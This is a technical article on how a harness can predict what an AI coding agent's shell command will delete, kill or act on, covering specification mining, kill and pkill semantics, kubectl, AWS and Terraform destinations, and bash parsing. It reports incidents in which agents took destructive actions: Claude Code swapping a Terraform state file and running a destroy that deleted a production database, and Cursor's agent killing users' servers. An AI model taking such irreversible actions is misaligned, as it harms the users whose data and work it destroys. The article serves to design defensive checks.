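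Experts make mistakes when annotating commands. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) reports that PaSh's annotations marked `grep` as stateless in every case. This is wrong for `grep -c`, which counts matching lines, so running it on two halves of a file gives two counts instead of one total. The annotations also marked `ps` as stateless, although its list of running processes depends on the state of the machine. Neither error affected PaSh's own tests.

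These classes don't show whether a command is safe. Lamprou and colleagues correct PaSh's label for `cp` from side-effectful to pure, because in their scheme a command can write to a file named in its arguments and still be pure. This definition suits a tool that splits work between processors, but a checker that let every pure command run would allow `cp` to overwrite the user's files.

Writing annotations by hand also takes time, and each program exists in several versions. In an earlier paper, Lazarek and colleagues suggested a shared repository where users contribute annotations, modelled on the one for TypeScript, a language that adds types to JavaScript.

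### Completion files

The files that shells use for tab completion partly describe many programs. When a user types part of a command and presses the tab key, the shell uses these files to suggest flags, file names or directories. They cover many programs that researchers have never annotated, and they can show, for example, that the word after `-o` is a path.

Shell completion files don't show what a command does to a path it is given. The completion files for `cat` and `rm` can both suggest file names, although `cat` reads the files and `rm` deletes them. Mistakes in completion files can also go unnoticed for years, because a user who doesn't get a suggestion only has to type a few more characters. Completion data is useful for dividing an argument list into its parts, but a tool needs another source for the command's effects.

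A grammar of valid calls has the same limit. Gupta, Gopinath and Zeller's *CLIFuzzer* gives one for `ls` in which `-w` takes a whole number and the operands are files. A testing tool can use this grammar to generate valid commands, but the grammar doesn't describe their effects.

### Mining a specification from the program

Caruca, the system that Lamprou and colleagues built, produces specifications by running a program many times and recording what it does. It has five steps:

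1. **Read the manual.** A language model, GPT-4o, gets the program's manual page or help text and three worked examples. It lists the flags, the operands and the type of each value, such as a path, a whole number or one of a fixed set of words. Caruca checks the form of the answer and gives the model up to three attempts.
2. **Generate calls.** Caruca combines up to four flags and fills in values of the right type. For a whole number it tries −1, 0 and 1.
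3. **Generate files.** It pairs each call with different starting conditions. A path may lead to a file, an empty directory, a directory with one item or nothing, and its parent directory may be missing too.
4. **Run the calls.** Each one runs in a sandbox that stores all file changes in a separate layer, so the real files stay the same. Caruca also records system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open or delete a file.
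5. **Derive the specification.** The starting conditions become the "before" part, and the recorded changes become the "after" part.

For `rm`, this gives 8,749,056 combinations of calls and files. When the path leads to an ordinary file, the simplified record of `rm path` is "read path, delete path". The language model isn't used in steps 2 to 5, so its errors about what a program deletes can't enter the specification directly.

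The limit of four flags comes from a study of more than 49,000 shell scripts on GitHub. Of about 665,000 calls, 64.7% had no flags and 29.0% had one. Only nine calls had five or more.

### How accurate the mined specifications are

Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's output with handwritten specifications for 60 commands and judged it correct for 59. The specifications came from four tools:

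| Tool | What its specifications describe | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| PaSh | Inputs, outputs and parallel running | 52 of 52 |
| POSH, which runs commands close to their data | Splitting of work and dependence on the working directory | 16 of 17 |
| ShellCheck | Wrong arguments and dangerous deletions | 6 of 6 |
| Shseer, an analyser that looks for file bugs | File states before and after a command | 18 of 18 |

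Caruca failed only on `git`, because it doesn't create the repository that `git` needs. This is a serious gap for coding agents, which use `git` often.

The result of 59 out of 60 is limited evidence about predicting targets, because most of the comparisons concern parallel running. Only the last two rows test knowledge of what a command deletes or overwrites. They contain no errors, but they are a small sample.

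The language model also read the manuals accurately, making no mistakes for 116 of 120 commands and getting 99.7% of all flags and arguments right. In one error, it missed three flags of `sort`, and Caruca can't test flags that aren't on its list.

Lamprou and colleagues report that Caruca's tests cover 97.78% of the calls in the GitHub scripts. Only 10% match exactly. Treating all paths of the same kind as equal, and all whole numbers as equal, raises the figure to 18%, and treating all other text as equal raises it to about 95%. Lamprou and colleagues point out that the last step isn't valid for programs such as `xargs`, which runs whatever command its arguments contain. If they apply that step only to programs such as `echo` and `grep`, the figure is about 35%.

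Caruca misses some cases from earlier sections. It doesn't create symbolic links, so it can't discover that `chmod -R` follows a link given as an operand. It doesn't vary environment variables either, so it misses the effect of `POSIXLY_CORRECT`. It also can't run the Mac versions of these programs, because its sandbox depends on Linux features.

Mining can also be slow. With up to four flags, Caruca finishes 80 of the 120 commands within an hour, but 24 take more than a day. With up to two flags, 103 finish within an hour. The slowest command, `convert`, is an image program with very many flags and would take an estimated 99 hours. A harness would therefore have to prepare its specifications in advance.

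### Programs without a specification

No library will cover every program that an agent runs. Lamprou and colleagues give this line from the build script of htmx, a web library:

```
uglifyjs -m eval -o dist/htmx.min.js dist/htmx.js
```

The program `uglifyjs` shrinks JavaScript files. Consider a command that gives it three arguments without hyphens: `eval` and two paths. `eval` is a setting, the first path is the file that the program overwrites, and the second is the file it reads. Without a specification, a checker can only guess these roles from the names and from the common use of `-o` for output.

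SaSh gives an unknown program an empty specification, so it assumes the program changes nothing. This suits a bug-finder, a tool that points out likely mistakes to a script's author. If it warned about every unfamiliar program, the author would soon stop reading the warnings. If it misses a bug, the author is no worse off than without the tool.

A gatekeeper decides whether an agent's command may run, so its silence counts as permission. If it used an empty specification, it would let every unknown program through as harmless. The two kinds of tool should therefore treat missing information differently:

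| Situation | Bug-finder | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown program | Assumes that it changes nothing | Asks for approval or runs it in a sandbox |
| Known program, unknown flag | Ignores the flag | Treats the call as unknown |
| `cp a b`, state of `b` unknown | Doesn't warn | Looks up `b` on the disk |

The gatekeeper can't limit the danger by checking only the paths in the command, because a program can change files that aren't named in its arguments. When the gatekeeper asks for approval, it should tell the user that the effects are unknown, instead of presenting a list of paths as if it were complete.

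A sandbox can replace some of these prompts. Caruca has a mode that examines a single call. A harness could use the same method to run an unknown command on a copy of the project and show the user which files changed. This doesn't work for a program that changes something on another machine, because the copy contains only local files.

Lazarek and colleagues propose another fallback, a monitor that watches a running script and stops it before an action that breaks a rule. The monitor needs only a rule, such as "delete nothing outside the project", and not a prediction of what the script will do. But monitoring slows the script down, and commands that ran before the monitor stopped it will have already made their changes.

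The number of prompts depends on how often unknown programs appear. In the GitHub scripts, the ten most common commands make up about 86% of calls, so even a small library would cover most of them. Agents may use a different mix, and many of their commands only read files, which is why coding agents keep lists of read-only commands. Such a list has to consider flags, because `find . -name '*.log'` only prints names, but adding `-delete` at the end makes it delete every file it finds.

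## Which processes will kill, pkill and killall signal?

A command that stops programs usually contains no path, so a checker has to look for its targets in the machine's list of running processes. A process is one running copy of a program. Unix gives each process a number, the PID, and records its parent, the process that started it. Each process belongs to a process group, which lets a shell stop all the programs started by one typed line together. `kill` and its relatives send signals, which are numbered messages. The default, `TERM` (15), is a request to exit, which the program can ignore or act on after saving its work. `KILL` (9) ends the process immediately, and a program can't block it.

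### What `kill` does with a number

The number after `kill` can stand for one process, a group or almost everything on the machine. The Linux manual page *kill(2)* describes four cases:

| Command | Processes that get the signal |
|---|---|
| `kill 2300` | Process 2300 |
| `kill 0` | Every process in the caller's own process group |
| `kill -- -2300` | Every process in group 2300 |
| `kill -- -1` | Every process that the caller may signal, except process 1 |

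Ordinary users can signal only their own processes, while the administrator can signal anyone's. A kill call to a process group succeeds if at least one process got the signal, so success doesn't mean that all of them got it.

A number after a hyphen can mean either a signal or a group of processes. In bash, `kill -1 2300` sends signal 1 to process 2300, while `kill -9 -1` sends signal 9 to everything the user is running. On Linux, the second command doesn't signal the process that makes the call. Because `kill` is built into bash, that process is the shell itself, so the shell keeps running, but the command kills a harness that runs as the same user.

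An empty variable does less harm here than with `rm`, because `kill $PID` has no target and prints an error. A wrong value can do more harm, for example when a script uses `kill -9 -$PID` to stop a whole process group. The main program in a container usually has process ID 1. If `$PID` holds that ID, the command becomes `kill -9 -1` and signals every process in the container that the user has permission to signal.

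Which processes `kill 0` signals depends on how the harness starts its shells. By default, Python's `subprocess` and Node's `spawn` leave the shell in the harness's own process group, so `kill 0` also signals the harness. Python's `start_new_session=True` and Node's `detached: true` put the shell in a separate group.

A shared process group may explain a crash in Claude Code. SynapseAI's *Background process termination crashes Claude Code in Docker containers* says that stopping a background process in a container also ended Claude Code, with exit code 137, which normally means signal 9. The workaround was to start the background server with `setsid`, which puts a program in a new group. This suggests that the signal was going to a group that included Claude Code. SynapseAI instead blames a misconfigured container, and it only summarises a user's report, so the shared group remains a guess.

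Anthropic has also fixed a bug in which Claude Code's background service on Linux killed itself and every running agent about every 50 seconds after a bad shutdown left a corrupted record of a worker process. A record with 0 or -1 in place of the process number could cause this, though there are other possible causes.

### How `pkill` and `killall` choose

`pkill` treats its argument as a regular expression, a search pattern in which a dot, for example, matches any character. According to *pgrep(1)*, the manual page it shares with the listing program `pgrep`, it normally searches only the process name. `killall` on Linux expects the exact name, as *killall(1)* explains:

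| Command on Linux | Processes it selects |
|---|---|
| `pkill node` | Names that contain `node` |
| `pkill -x node` | The exact name `node` |
| `pkill -f node` | Full command lines that contain `node`, even in a folder name |
| `killall node` | The exact name `node` |
| `killall -r node` | Names that contain `node` |
| `killall /usr/bin/node` | Any process running that file, whatever its name |

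Linux stores only the first 15 characters of a process name. A program called `background-worker` appears as `background-work`, so `pkill background-worker` finds nothing. `killall background-worker` tries to find the full name, but if it can't, it compares only the first 15 characters and may also signal `background-workshop`. With the `-e` flag, `killall` skips these uncertain matches.

Quoting an empty variable makes `pkill` more dangerous. If `NAME` is empty, `pkill $NAME` stops with an error because it has no pattern. But `pkill "$NAME"` receives an empty pattern, which on Linux matches every process name, so it signals everything the user is running.

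`killall` also matches processes inside containers by default. If an administrator runs `killall nginx` on a machine with several containers, it stops the `nginx` web server in each container and on the machine itself.

On some other Unix systems, `killall` is a shutdown command that doesn't take a process name. Oracle's *killall* manual page for Solaris says it kills all active processes that aren't part of the shutdown, and that only the administrator can run it. The Linux manual warns that `killall name` may not have the desired effect on other systems, "especially when done by a privileged user". The Mac version selects processes by name.

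### Eight processes

Suppose that an agent on Ana's Linux machine has edited `server.js` and wants to restart the web server, process 2300. It considers two lines, `pkill node; node server.js` and `pkill -f server; node server.js`. All eight processes belong to Ana:

| Number | Name | Command line | Role | `pkill node` | `pkill -f server` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | `node_exporter` | `./node_exporter` | Monitoring | Signals | |
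| 2100 | `node` | `node /opt/agent/cli.js` | The harness | Signals | |
| 2110 | `node` | `node /opt/agent/tool-server.js` | The harness's helper | Signals | Signals |
| 2200 | `node` | `node build.js` | Another project's build | Signals | |
| 2300 | `node` | `node server.js` | The intended target | Signals | Signals |
| 2400 | `vim` | `vim server.js` | Ana's text editor | | Signals |
| 2500 | `python3` | `python3 -m http.server 8000` | A second web server | | Signals |
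| 2600 | `bash` | `bash -c` and the agent's line | The agent's shell | | Signals |

Each command signals five processes, only one of which is the target. `pkill node` ends the agent's session by stopping the harness. The shell doesn't match, so it may still start the new server, but no agent would be left to read the output. `killall node` would not signal the monitoring program, but it would still stop the harness.

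`pkill -f server` leaves the harness running but kills both the old server and the shell, because the shell's command line also contains `server`. The shell dies before it runs `node server.js`, so no new server starts. The common trick of writing the pattern as `[s]erver`, which matches `server` but not its own text, wouldn't help here, because the shell's command line also contains `node server.js`.

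`pkill` never signals itself, but on Linux it does signal its ancestors, such as the shell and the harness, unless the user adds `-A`. On a Mac it skips them by default. A command that works in a test on a Mac can therefore kill its own shell on Linux.

`pkill -fx 'node server.js'` is safer because the whole command line has to match, and in this table only process 2300 does. If Ana were also running another project's server as `node server.js`, the command would stop both. A checker can tell them apart by their working directories, which Linux shows at `/proc/<pid>/cwd`.

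### Reports from users

A user of Antigravity, Google's AI code editor, reported that killing "node" crashed the whole editor, including the agent. Whether killing "node" also kills an agent's harness depends on the harness's version. Claude Code's process appeared as `node` until version 1.0.17, which changed its title to `claude`, according to ClaudeLog's *claude code release notes*. Anthropic's *Changelog* shows that since version 2.1.113, from April 2026, the `claude` command starts a native program. `pkill node` should now miss Claude Code itself but still signal the user's Node servers and any helper programs that run on Node.

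Agents also stop work that belongs to the user. *Cursor occupying ports and not freeing up when the terminal window*, a bug report about the code editor Cursor, complains that the agent sometimes kills the user's development server and starts its own. Another Cursor report, *IDE bug. Agent is waiting sandbox response?*, includes a command that selects processes by network port:

```
lsof -ti:3000 | xargs kill -9
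```

This user complained only that the agent kept waiting after the command. But `lsof -ti:3000` lists processes at both ends of a connection, so `kill` would also signal a browser that has the site open. Adding `-sTCP:LISTEN` limits the list to the server. These are individual complaints, so they show that such accidents happen but not how often.

### What a preview with `pgrep` shows

`pgrep` accepts nearly the same flags as `pkill` but prints the matches instead of signalling them. On Linux, `pgrep -af server` prints each matching process ID with its full command line. On a Mac, `-a` means "include ancestors", so the equivalent command is `pgrep -fl server`.

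A `pgrep` preview can miss the agent's own shell. When `bash -c` has only one simple command to run, bash usually replaces itself with that program, so `pgrep` finds no shell. With `pkill -f server; node server.js`, the shell keeps running, and `pkill` targets it too. The preview can also list other users' processes that `pkill` has no permission to signal. A checker can test each process ID with `kill -0`, which checks for permission without sending a signal.

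The machine may also have a different version of `pgrep` from the one the harness expects. *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug* describes a Mac where Claude Code ran `pgrep -P` to list the children of one process, but a non-Apple version of `pgrep` returned every process on the system. The author suspected that Claude Code then ran `pgrep` again for each result, so the number of processes grew rapidly. Going back to Apple's version fixed the problem. A harness that used such a list to decide what to kill would have done far more damage.

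To protect itself, a harness can use the preview to block any command that matches its own process, an ancestor or one of its helpers. It can find its ancestors by starting from its own process ID and following the chain of parents. This should produce few false positives, because an agent rarely has a reason to end its own session. The harness can also record which processes the agent started and require approval before the agent stops any other process.

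A list of processes, like a list of wildcard matches, can be out of date by the time the command runs. `pkill` searches again, so it also signals matching processes that started after the list was made.

### Children and restarts

Stopping a process doesn't necessarily stop its children. If Ana kills a script that started a web server, the server can keep running and hold its port, so a new server can't start on that port. *Bug* (2026) reports that Gemini CLI starts a second copy of itself with more memory. The first copy doesn't pass signals on, so stopping it leaves the second one running.

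Leftover processes encourage people to use broader patterns. In *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*, a Cursor user on Linux found it tedious to "pkill -f random stuff after every canceled command". A checker can list the children of process 2300 with `pgrep -P 2300` and warn that the command won't signal them.

A supervisor is a program that restarts others when they stop. On most Linux systems this is systemd. With the setting `Restart=on-failure`, it treats an exit caused by `TERM` as normal and leaves the service off, but it restarts the service after `KILL`. With `Restart=always`, it restarts the service in both cases. If systemd restarts the service, the prediction "process 2300 will end" is still correct, but the server will soon be running again under another process number.

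### Reused process numbers and pidfd

After a process ends, the system can give its process ID to a new process. Linux assigns IDs in rising order and starts again from the bottom when it reaches a limit. The traditional limit is 32,768, and many current systems allow about 4 million. At the lower limit, a build that starts 100 processes a second uses up all the IDs in about five and a half minutes. If the user takes an hour to approve `kill 2300`, that ID may belong to a different process.

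Files that store process numbers carry the same risk for longer. `kill $(cat server.pid)` can signal an unrelated process if the server crashed last week and left the file behind. In Claude Code, background agents once failed to start after a crash because a lock file contained a process number that the system had since reused.

Linux 5.1 introduced a way to signal a process without relying on its number. Corbet (2019), in *Rethinking race-free process signaling*, calls the reuse of numbers the fundamental problem that it addresses. A pidfd is a handle that refers to one particular process for as long as the handle is open. A harness could use it like this:

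1. Open a pidfd for process 2300.
2. Check the process's name, command line and working directory, and get the user's approval if necessary.
3. Send the signal through the pidfd, using the system call `pidfd_send_signal`.

If process 2300 ends during step 2, step 3 fails with the error "no such process", even if a new process has the number 2300. A harness that checked the process before opening the pidfd could get a handle to the wrong process. The manual page *pidfd_send_signal(2)* also describes how a program can get a pidfd when it creates a process, which suits a harness that starts its own servers.

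`pkill` uses a pidfd where it can. Its manual doesn't specify whether it opens the pidfd before or after comparing the name, and only opening it before removes the risk completely. Bash's built-in `kill` uses the plain process ID. Python has had functions for both system calls since version 3.9, but they work only on Linux. On a Mac, a harness can record the process's start time during the check and compare it just before sending the signal, which leaves much less time for the process ID to be reused.

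### Commands that don't name a process

Some commands stop processes by way of a file, a port, a service or a container:

| Command | What it stops | How to list the processes first |
|---|---|---|
| `fuser -k 3000/tcp` | Processes using local port 3000 | `fuser -v 3000/tcp` |
| `fuser -km /mnt/big` | Processes using any file on the disk mounted there | `fuser -vm /mnt/big` |
| `systemctl stop web` | Normally all processes of the service `web`, including children | `systemctl status web` |
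| `docker stop web` | All processes in the container `web` | `docker top web` |

`fuser -k` sends `KILL` by default, which gives programs no chance to save their work. By default, `docker stop` sends `TERM` to the container's main process, then `KILL` if it is still running ten seconds later. When the main process ends, Linux kills every other process in the container.

`systemctl stop` also stops any service that requires the named one. `systemctl stop docker` stops Docker and, with the default settings, every container on the machine. A later `docker` command may start the service again, because systemd can keep listening for requests to it.

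The second `fuser` command is dangerous if the disk isn't mounted. `/mnt/big` is then an ordinary folder on the main disk, and `-m` selects every process that uses a file on that disk, which may be nearly all running processes. With `-M` added, `fuser` acts only if the path is a mount point.

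## Which machine, cluster or environment will the command act on?

`docker stop web` stops a container named `web`, but the command doesn't name the machine. It may act on a developer's laptop or on a server that thousands of customers use, depending on a setting that the developer or an agent chose earlier. Many programs that manage servers keep the destination in a configuration file or an environment variable, so the same command can act on a test system one day and the live production system the next.

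Such a mistake often produces no error. Teams tend to build their test systems as copies of production, with the same names, so `web` exists in both.

### Tracing `kubectl delete pod web`

Kubernetes runs containers on a group of machines called a cluster. A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together. Namespaces divide a cluster, so two pods can both be named `web` if they are in different namespaces. The program `kubectl` sends commands to a cluster. It reads addresses and login details from kubeconfig files, which also define contexts, or named combinations of cluster, user and namespace.

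Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files* gives the order in which `kubectl` works out the cluster:

1. **Files.** If the command has the flag `--kubeconfig`, `kubectl` reads only that file. Otherwise it merges the files listed in the variable `KUBECONFIG`. If that variable doesn't exist, it reads `~/.kube/config`.
2. **Context.** The flag `--context` comes first, then the `current-context` entry in the files.
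3. **Cluster.** The flag `--cluster` comes first, then the cluster named in the context.
4. **Address.** The flag `--server` comes first, then the address that the files give for the cluster. Without an address, the command fails.

For the namespace, `--namespace` comes first and the context second. If neither gives one, `kubectl` uses the namespace `default`.

Suppose that Ana has two files. The current context is `test` in `test.yaml` and `production` in `live.yaml`, and each context leads to its own cluster:

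| `KUBECONFIG` | Command | Cluster that loses the pod |
|---|---|---|
| `test.yaml:live.yaml` | `kubectl delete pod web` | Test |
| `live.yaml:test.yaml` | `kubectl delete pod web` | Production |
| `live.yaml:test.yaml` | `kubectl --context=test delete pod web` | Test |

The order of the files matters because kubectl uses the value from the first file that sets it. If both files define a cluster named `main`, kubectl ignores the second definition, so a context in the second file that refers to `main` points to the first file's cluster. This can easily happen with kubeadm, a common program for setting up clusters, because it names every cluster `kubernetes` by default. A checker therefore has to look up the address that a context's name resolves to.

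If an agent runs inside a pod, `kubectl` can connect to the surrounding cluster with the pod's own credentials, according to the Kubernetes documentation. It uses the namespace in the `POD_NAMESPACE` variable or, if that is unset, the pod's namespace. If the pod is in production and its account has permission to delete pods, the agent can delete production pods without a kubeconfig file.

Kubernetes' *Kubectl user preferences (kuberc)* describes a personal settings file that can make `kubectl delete` ask for confirmation. Someone who relies on that prompt won't see it on a computer without the file.

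### AWS, Docker, Terraform and ssh

Other programs have their own orders of precedence. The table lists the settings that override others first:

| Program | Settings that decide the destination | How to look it up |
|---|---|---|
| `aws` | Flags, environment variables, configuration files | `aws configure list` |
| `docker` | Flags, environment variables, stored context | `docker context ls` |
| `terraform` | `TF_WORKSPACE`, selected workspace | `terraform workspace show` |
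| `ssh` | Flags, the user's file, the system's file | `ssh -G` and the host's name |

**AWS** is Amazon's cloud service. A command acts on one account, usually in one region (a group of data centres). A profile stores login details and a region under a name, and the environment variable `AWS_PROFILE` selects one. But AWS warns that access keys in environment variables override the keys in that profile. If production's keys are still set in a terminal's environment variables, commands still go to production after setting `AWS_PROFILE=test`. The flag `--profile test` avoids this because flags override environment variables.

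The region can still be wrong, because the variable `AWS_DEFAULT_REGION` overrides the profile's region even when the command has `--profile`. `aws configure list` prints the values in use and where each came from. On a server rented from Amazon, a command can also work without stored login details, because `aws` can use the permissions given to the server.

**Docker** uses contexts too. Each one contains the address of a Docker service, on the same machine or another. `docker context use` saves a default context, which Docker uses only if the user hasn't set `DOCKER_HOST`, `DOCKER_CONTEXT`, `--host` or `--context`.

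HashiCorp's **Terraform** creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. It records them in a state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything recorded there, so the command's text doesn't name its targets. Workspaces let one directory have several state files, and HashiCorp's *Manage Workspaces Overview* describes them as technically equivalent to renaming the state file. Terraform stores the selected workspace's name in a hidden `.terraform` folder in the working directory, so running `cd` to the wrong directory can also select the wrong state. The environment variable `TF_WORKSPACE` overrides the selection, according to a copy of the documentation hosted by Mintlify.

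**ssh** runs commands on another machine. In `ssh web-live`, the name may be an alias from a configuration file. NetBSD's *ssh_config(5)* explains that ssh reads the flags, then `~/.ssh/config`, then `/etc/ssh/ssh_config`, and keeps the first value it finds for each setting. openSUSE's *SSH_CONFIG(5)* adds a third file, supplied by the vendor, at the end of this order. The rule can surprise someone who expects the most specific entry to win:

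```
Host web*
    HostName test.example.com
Host web-live
    HostName live.example.com
```

`ssh web-live` connects to `test.example.com` because the name matches both patterns and `ssh` keeps the address set by the first. `ssh -G web-live` prints the resolved settings without connecting, but it can still have side effects because a `Match exec` entry runs a command to decide whether it applies.

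### The GitLab deletion of January 2017

A person can also be logged in to the wrong machine. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had a live database on `db1.cluster.gitlab.com`, the primary, and a standby copy on `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`, the secondary. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how heavy load broke the copying between them. To restart it, an engineer had to empty the data directory on the secondary and copy the whole database from the primary again.

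The engineer emptied the directory on `db2`, but the copying program then hung without any useful message. At about 23:30 UTC he suspected that the failed attempts had left files behind and decided to empty the directory again, but he ran the command on `db1` instead. He stopped it within a second or two of noticing, by which time the command had removed around 300 GB. An earlier report by GitLab put the remainder at about 4.5 GB. A colleague later explained that the copying program normally waits in silence, so the second deletion wasn't necessary.

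GitLab lost the changes made to the database since 17:20 UTC. It estimated the loss at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Code repositories survived because GitLab stored them separately. GitLab could restore the database to its 17:20 state partly by luck, because an engineer had taken a snapshot by hand at that time for an unrelated test. The last automatic snapshot was almost 24 hours old.

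GitLab's daily backups had failed because the backup script's behavior also depended on which machine it ran on. The script chose its version of PostgreSQL's export program by looking at the local database directory. It ran on an application server, which had no such directory, so it used version 9.2 on a 9.6 database and stopped with an error. The mail server rejected the warning emails. GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours.

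The path and the operation were right for `db2`, so a list of critical paths would have stopped the intended deletion as well as the accidental one. The machine's name would have told them apart:

```
[ "$(hostname -f)" = "db2.cluster.gitlab.com" ] && rm -rf "$DATADIR"
```

If `hostname` fails, the comparison also fails and `rm` doesn't run. Measuring the directory first would probably have worked too, because the engineer expected a few leftover files and `du -sh` would have shown about 300 GB.

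Afterwards GitLab began taking snapshots every hour instead of once a day. It also planned backup monitoring, automatic recovery tests and a shell prompt to make each machine easier to recognise. It decided against restricting commands, arguing that a safer `rm` wouldn't protect against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. That is a good argument for backups, but a check before deletion can still help. The new prompt would do little for most agents, since a shell started with `bash -c` doesn't print one. A harness would have to add the machine's name to each result.

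### A `terraform destroy` with the wrong state file

On 26 February 2026 an agent deleted the production system of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering, with a command that would have been correct a little earlier. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. He managed both projects with one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

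Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list, cancelled the run, and asked Claude Code to find and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of his old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. Claude Code unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one without Grigorev noticing.

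| Moment | State file in use | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run on the new computer | None | Nothing |
| After the cancelled run | New file, listing the duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | Old file, listing the course platform | Production |

Claude Code then proposed `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it run. The command deleted the network, the load balancers and the database, along with the database's automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of students' work, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

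Fortune (2026) attributes the incident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That explains the duplicates but not the deletion, because without the old state file `terraform destroy` couldn't have deleted the original database. The agent was wrong about which resources the current state file described. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, based on an interview with Grigorev, also cites a mode that skips permission prompts as a cause. A prompt showing only the command might not have helped, since Grigorev had already read the proposal and seen nothing wrong.

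Checking the AWS account wouldn't have helped either, because the duplicates and the production system were managed together. `terraform state list` would have printed the resources that Terraform was about to delete, including the production database. A checker could also have noticed that the state file had been replaced by comparing its lineage, an identifier that Terraform creates with each state file and keeps through later updates. A change of lineage within the same directory is a good reason to stop.

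Grigorev moved the state file to online storage, where it doesn't depend on one computer, and turned on deletion protection for the database. AWS then blocks deletion of the database until someone turns the protection off, whichever state file the command uses. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

### Resolving the destination before the command

A checker can ask the program for its current destination, using the lookup commands above, and compare the answer with the destination that the user intended. For `kubectl`, this line prints the address of the current context's cluster:

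```
kubectl config view --minify -o jsonpath='{.clusters[0].cluster.server}'
```

The checker must run the lookup with the same user, working directory and environment variables as the real command, plus any flags in that command that change the destination. For AWS, `aws sts get-caller-identity` returns the account number, which is more reliable than the profile name.

The harness can also require commands that change something to include their destination:

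| Destination left to settings | Destination in the command |
|---|---|
| `kubectl delete pod web` | `kubectl --context=test --namespace=shop delete pod web` |
| `aws dynamodb delete-table --table-name orders` | `aws --profile test --region eu-west-1 dynamodb delete-table --table-name orders` |
| `docker stop web` | `docker --context test stop web` |
| `terraform destroy` | `TF_WORKSPACE=test terraform destroy` |

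This makes the agent commit to a destination that the person approving the command can see. Applying the rule to read-only commands, such as `kubectl get pods`, would add interruptions without preventing any deletions.

An explicit flag can still have an empty value. If `CTX` is empty or unset, `kubectl --context="$CTX" delete pod web` uses the current context, as if the flag were missing. Writing `"${CTX:?}"` in place of `"$CTX"` stops the command instead. If a lookup fails, times out or depends on a value that doesn't exist yet, the checker should treat the destination as unknown and ask for approval rather than assume that the command will stay on the local machine.

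### When the answer changes or misleads

A context can change between the check and the command. `kubectl config use-context` writes the choice to a kubeconfig file, so it affects every terminal that uses the file. Suppose a checker finds the context `test` at 10:00 and asks Ana to approve `kubectl delete pod web`. At 10:01 she switches to `production` in another terminal, and at 10:02 she approves the command, which deletes the pod from production. If the command had included `--context=test`, it would have used the test context despite her switch. The same can happen with stored Docker contexts, and with Terraform workspaces when two terminals share a directory.

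Environment variables, by contrast, may not persist between commands. If the harness starts a new shell for each command, `export AWS_PROFILE=test` has no effect on the next command, which may use the default profile. A destination can also change within a line. In `kubectl config use-context production && kubectl delete pod web`, a checker that looks up the context before the line runs will find the old one, so it has to track the switch as it would a `cd`.

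Even when the address is resolved correctly, the command may act on a different machine. Developers often use `ssh` or `kubectl port-forward` to open a tunnel, which sends traffic from a port on their own machine to a remote one. A database command addressed to `localhost` may then change data in production. A checker can find out which process is listening on the port. If it is `ssh` or `kubectl`, the checker needs that process's command line to find out where the traffic goes.

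Separate credentials protect against several of these failures. A harness can give the agent its own kubeconfig file with access only to the test cluster, so switching context in Ana's terminals can't give the agent access to production. Terraform workspaces don't provide this separation. HashiCorp advises against using them to isolate systems that need different credentials, because the workspaces in a directory share a backend, where Terraform stores their state.

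## Why can bash not be fully parsed before it runs?

Before a checker can resolve a path or a cluster, it has to find the commands in the text. Parsing is the step that divides the text into commands, arguments, operators such as `&&`, and structures such as loops. No tool can do this correctly in advance for every bash script. People often run this limit together with two others that have different causes:

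| Limit | Example | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| The syntax can depend on commands that ran earlier | `!(rm notes.txt)` | The shell's settings when it reads the line |
| The text doesn't contain the expanded values | `rm -r "$OUT"` | The value of `OUT` when `rm` starts |
| No method can predict the behaviour of every program | `python3 search.py; rm -r build` | In the worst case, only running it |

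The limit in the last row follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will finish. In the example, `rm` runs only if `search.py` finishes, so no procedure can determine, for every possible `search.py`, whether the command will delete `build`. The same limit applies to Python and any other general programming language. A tool can still give correct answers for many programs and answer "unknown" for the rest.

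### Syntax that depends on earlier commands

Bash reads one complete line, or several if a structure such as a loop spans them, and runs what it has read before reading more. A command can therefore change how bash reads the lines below it. Andy Chu (2017), in *Announcement*, contrasts bash with his own shell, Oils, which parses a whole program before running any of it.

**Aliases** are one way to do this. An alias replaces a command's name with other text, which can contain operators:

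```
alias note='date >> log.txt;'
note rm -r build
```

With the alias active, the second line becomes two commands, `date >> log.txt` and `rm -r build`. Without it, the line is one call to a program named `note`, with `rm`, `-r` and `build` as arguments. If the alias were defined on the same line, bash would not expand it there, because bash reads the whole line before running any of it.

**Extended wildcards** are patterns that bash recognises only when the option `extglob` is on. For example, `rm -r !(keep.txt)` deletes everything visible except `keep.txt`. With the option off, which is the default in scripts, the same line is a syntax error. Some lines are valid either way, with different meanings:

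```
if [ -d build ]; then shopt -s extglob; fi
!(rm notes.txt)
```

The last line contains an `rm` command only if the directory `build` doesn't exist. In that case `extglob` stays off, and bash treats the exclamation mark as "not" and the parentheses as a group of commands, so it deletes `notes.txt`. If `build` exists, the line is a pattern that matches every visible file except one named `rm notes.txt`. Bash replaces the pattern with the matching names and tries to run the first one as a program.

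**Array subscripts** are the basis of Chu's argument in *Parsing Bash is Undecidable* (2016). Bash has indexed arrays, which number their entries, and associative arrays, which label them with text. The same assignment means different things for each:

```
b=1
array[X=b+2*3]=c
```

| | Indexed array | Associative array |
|---|---|---|
| How bash reads the subscript | As arithmetic | As plain text |
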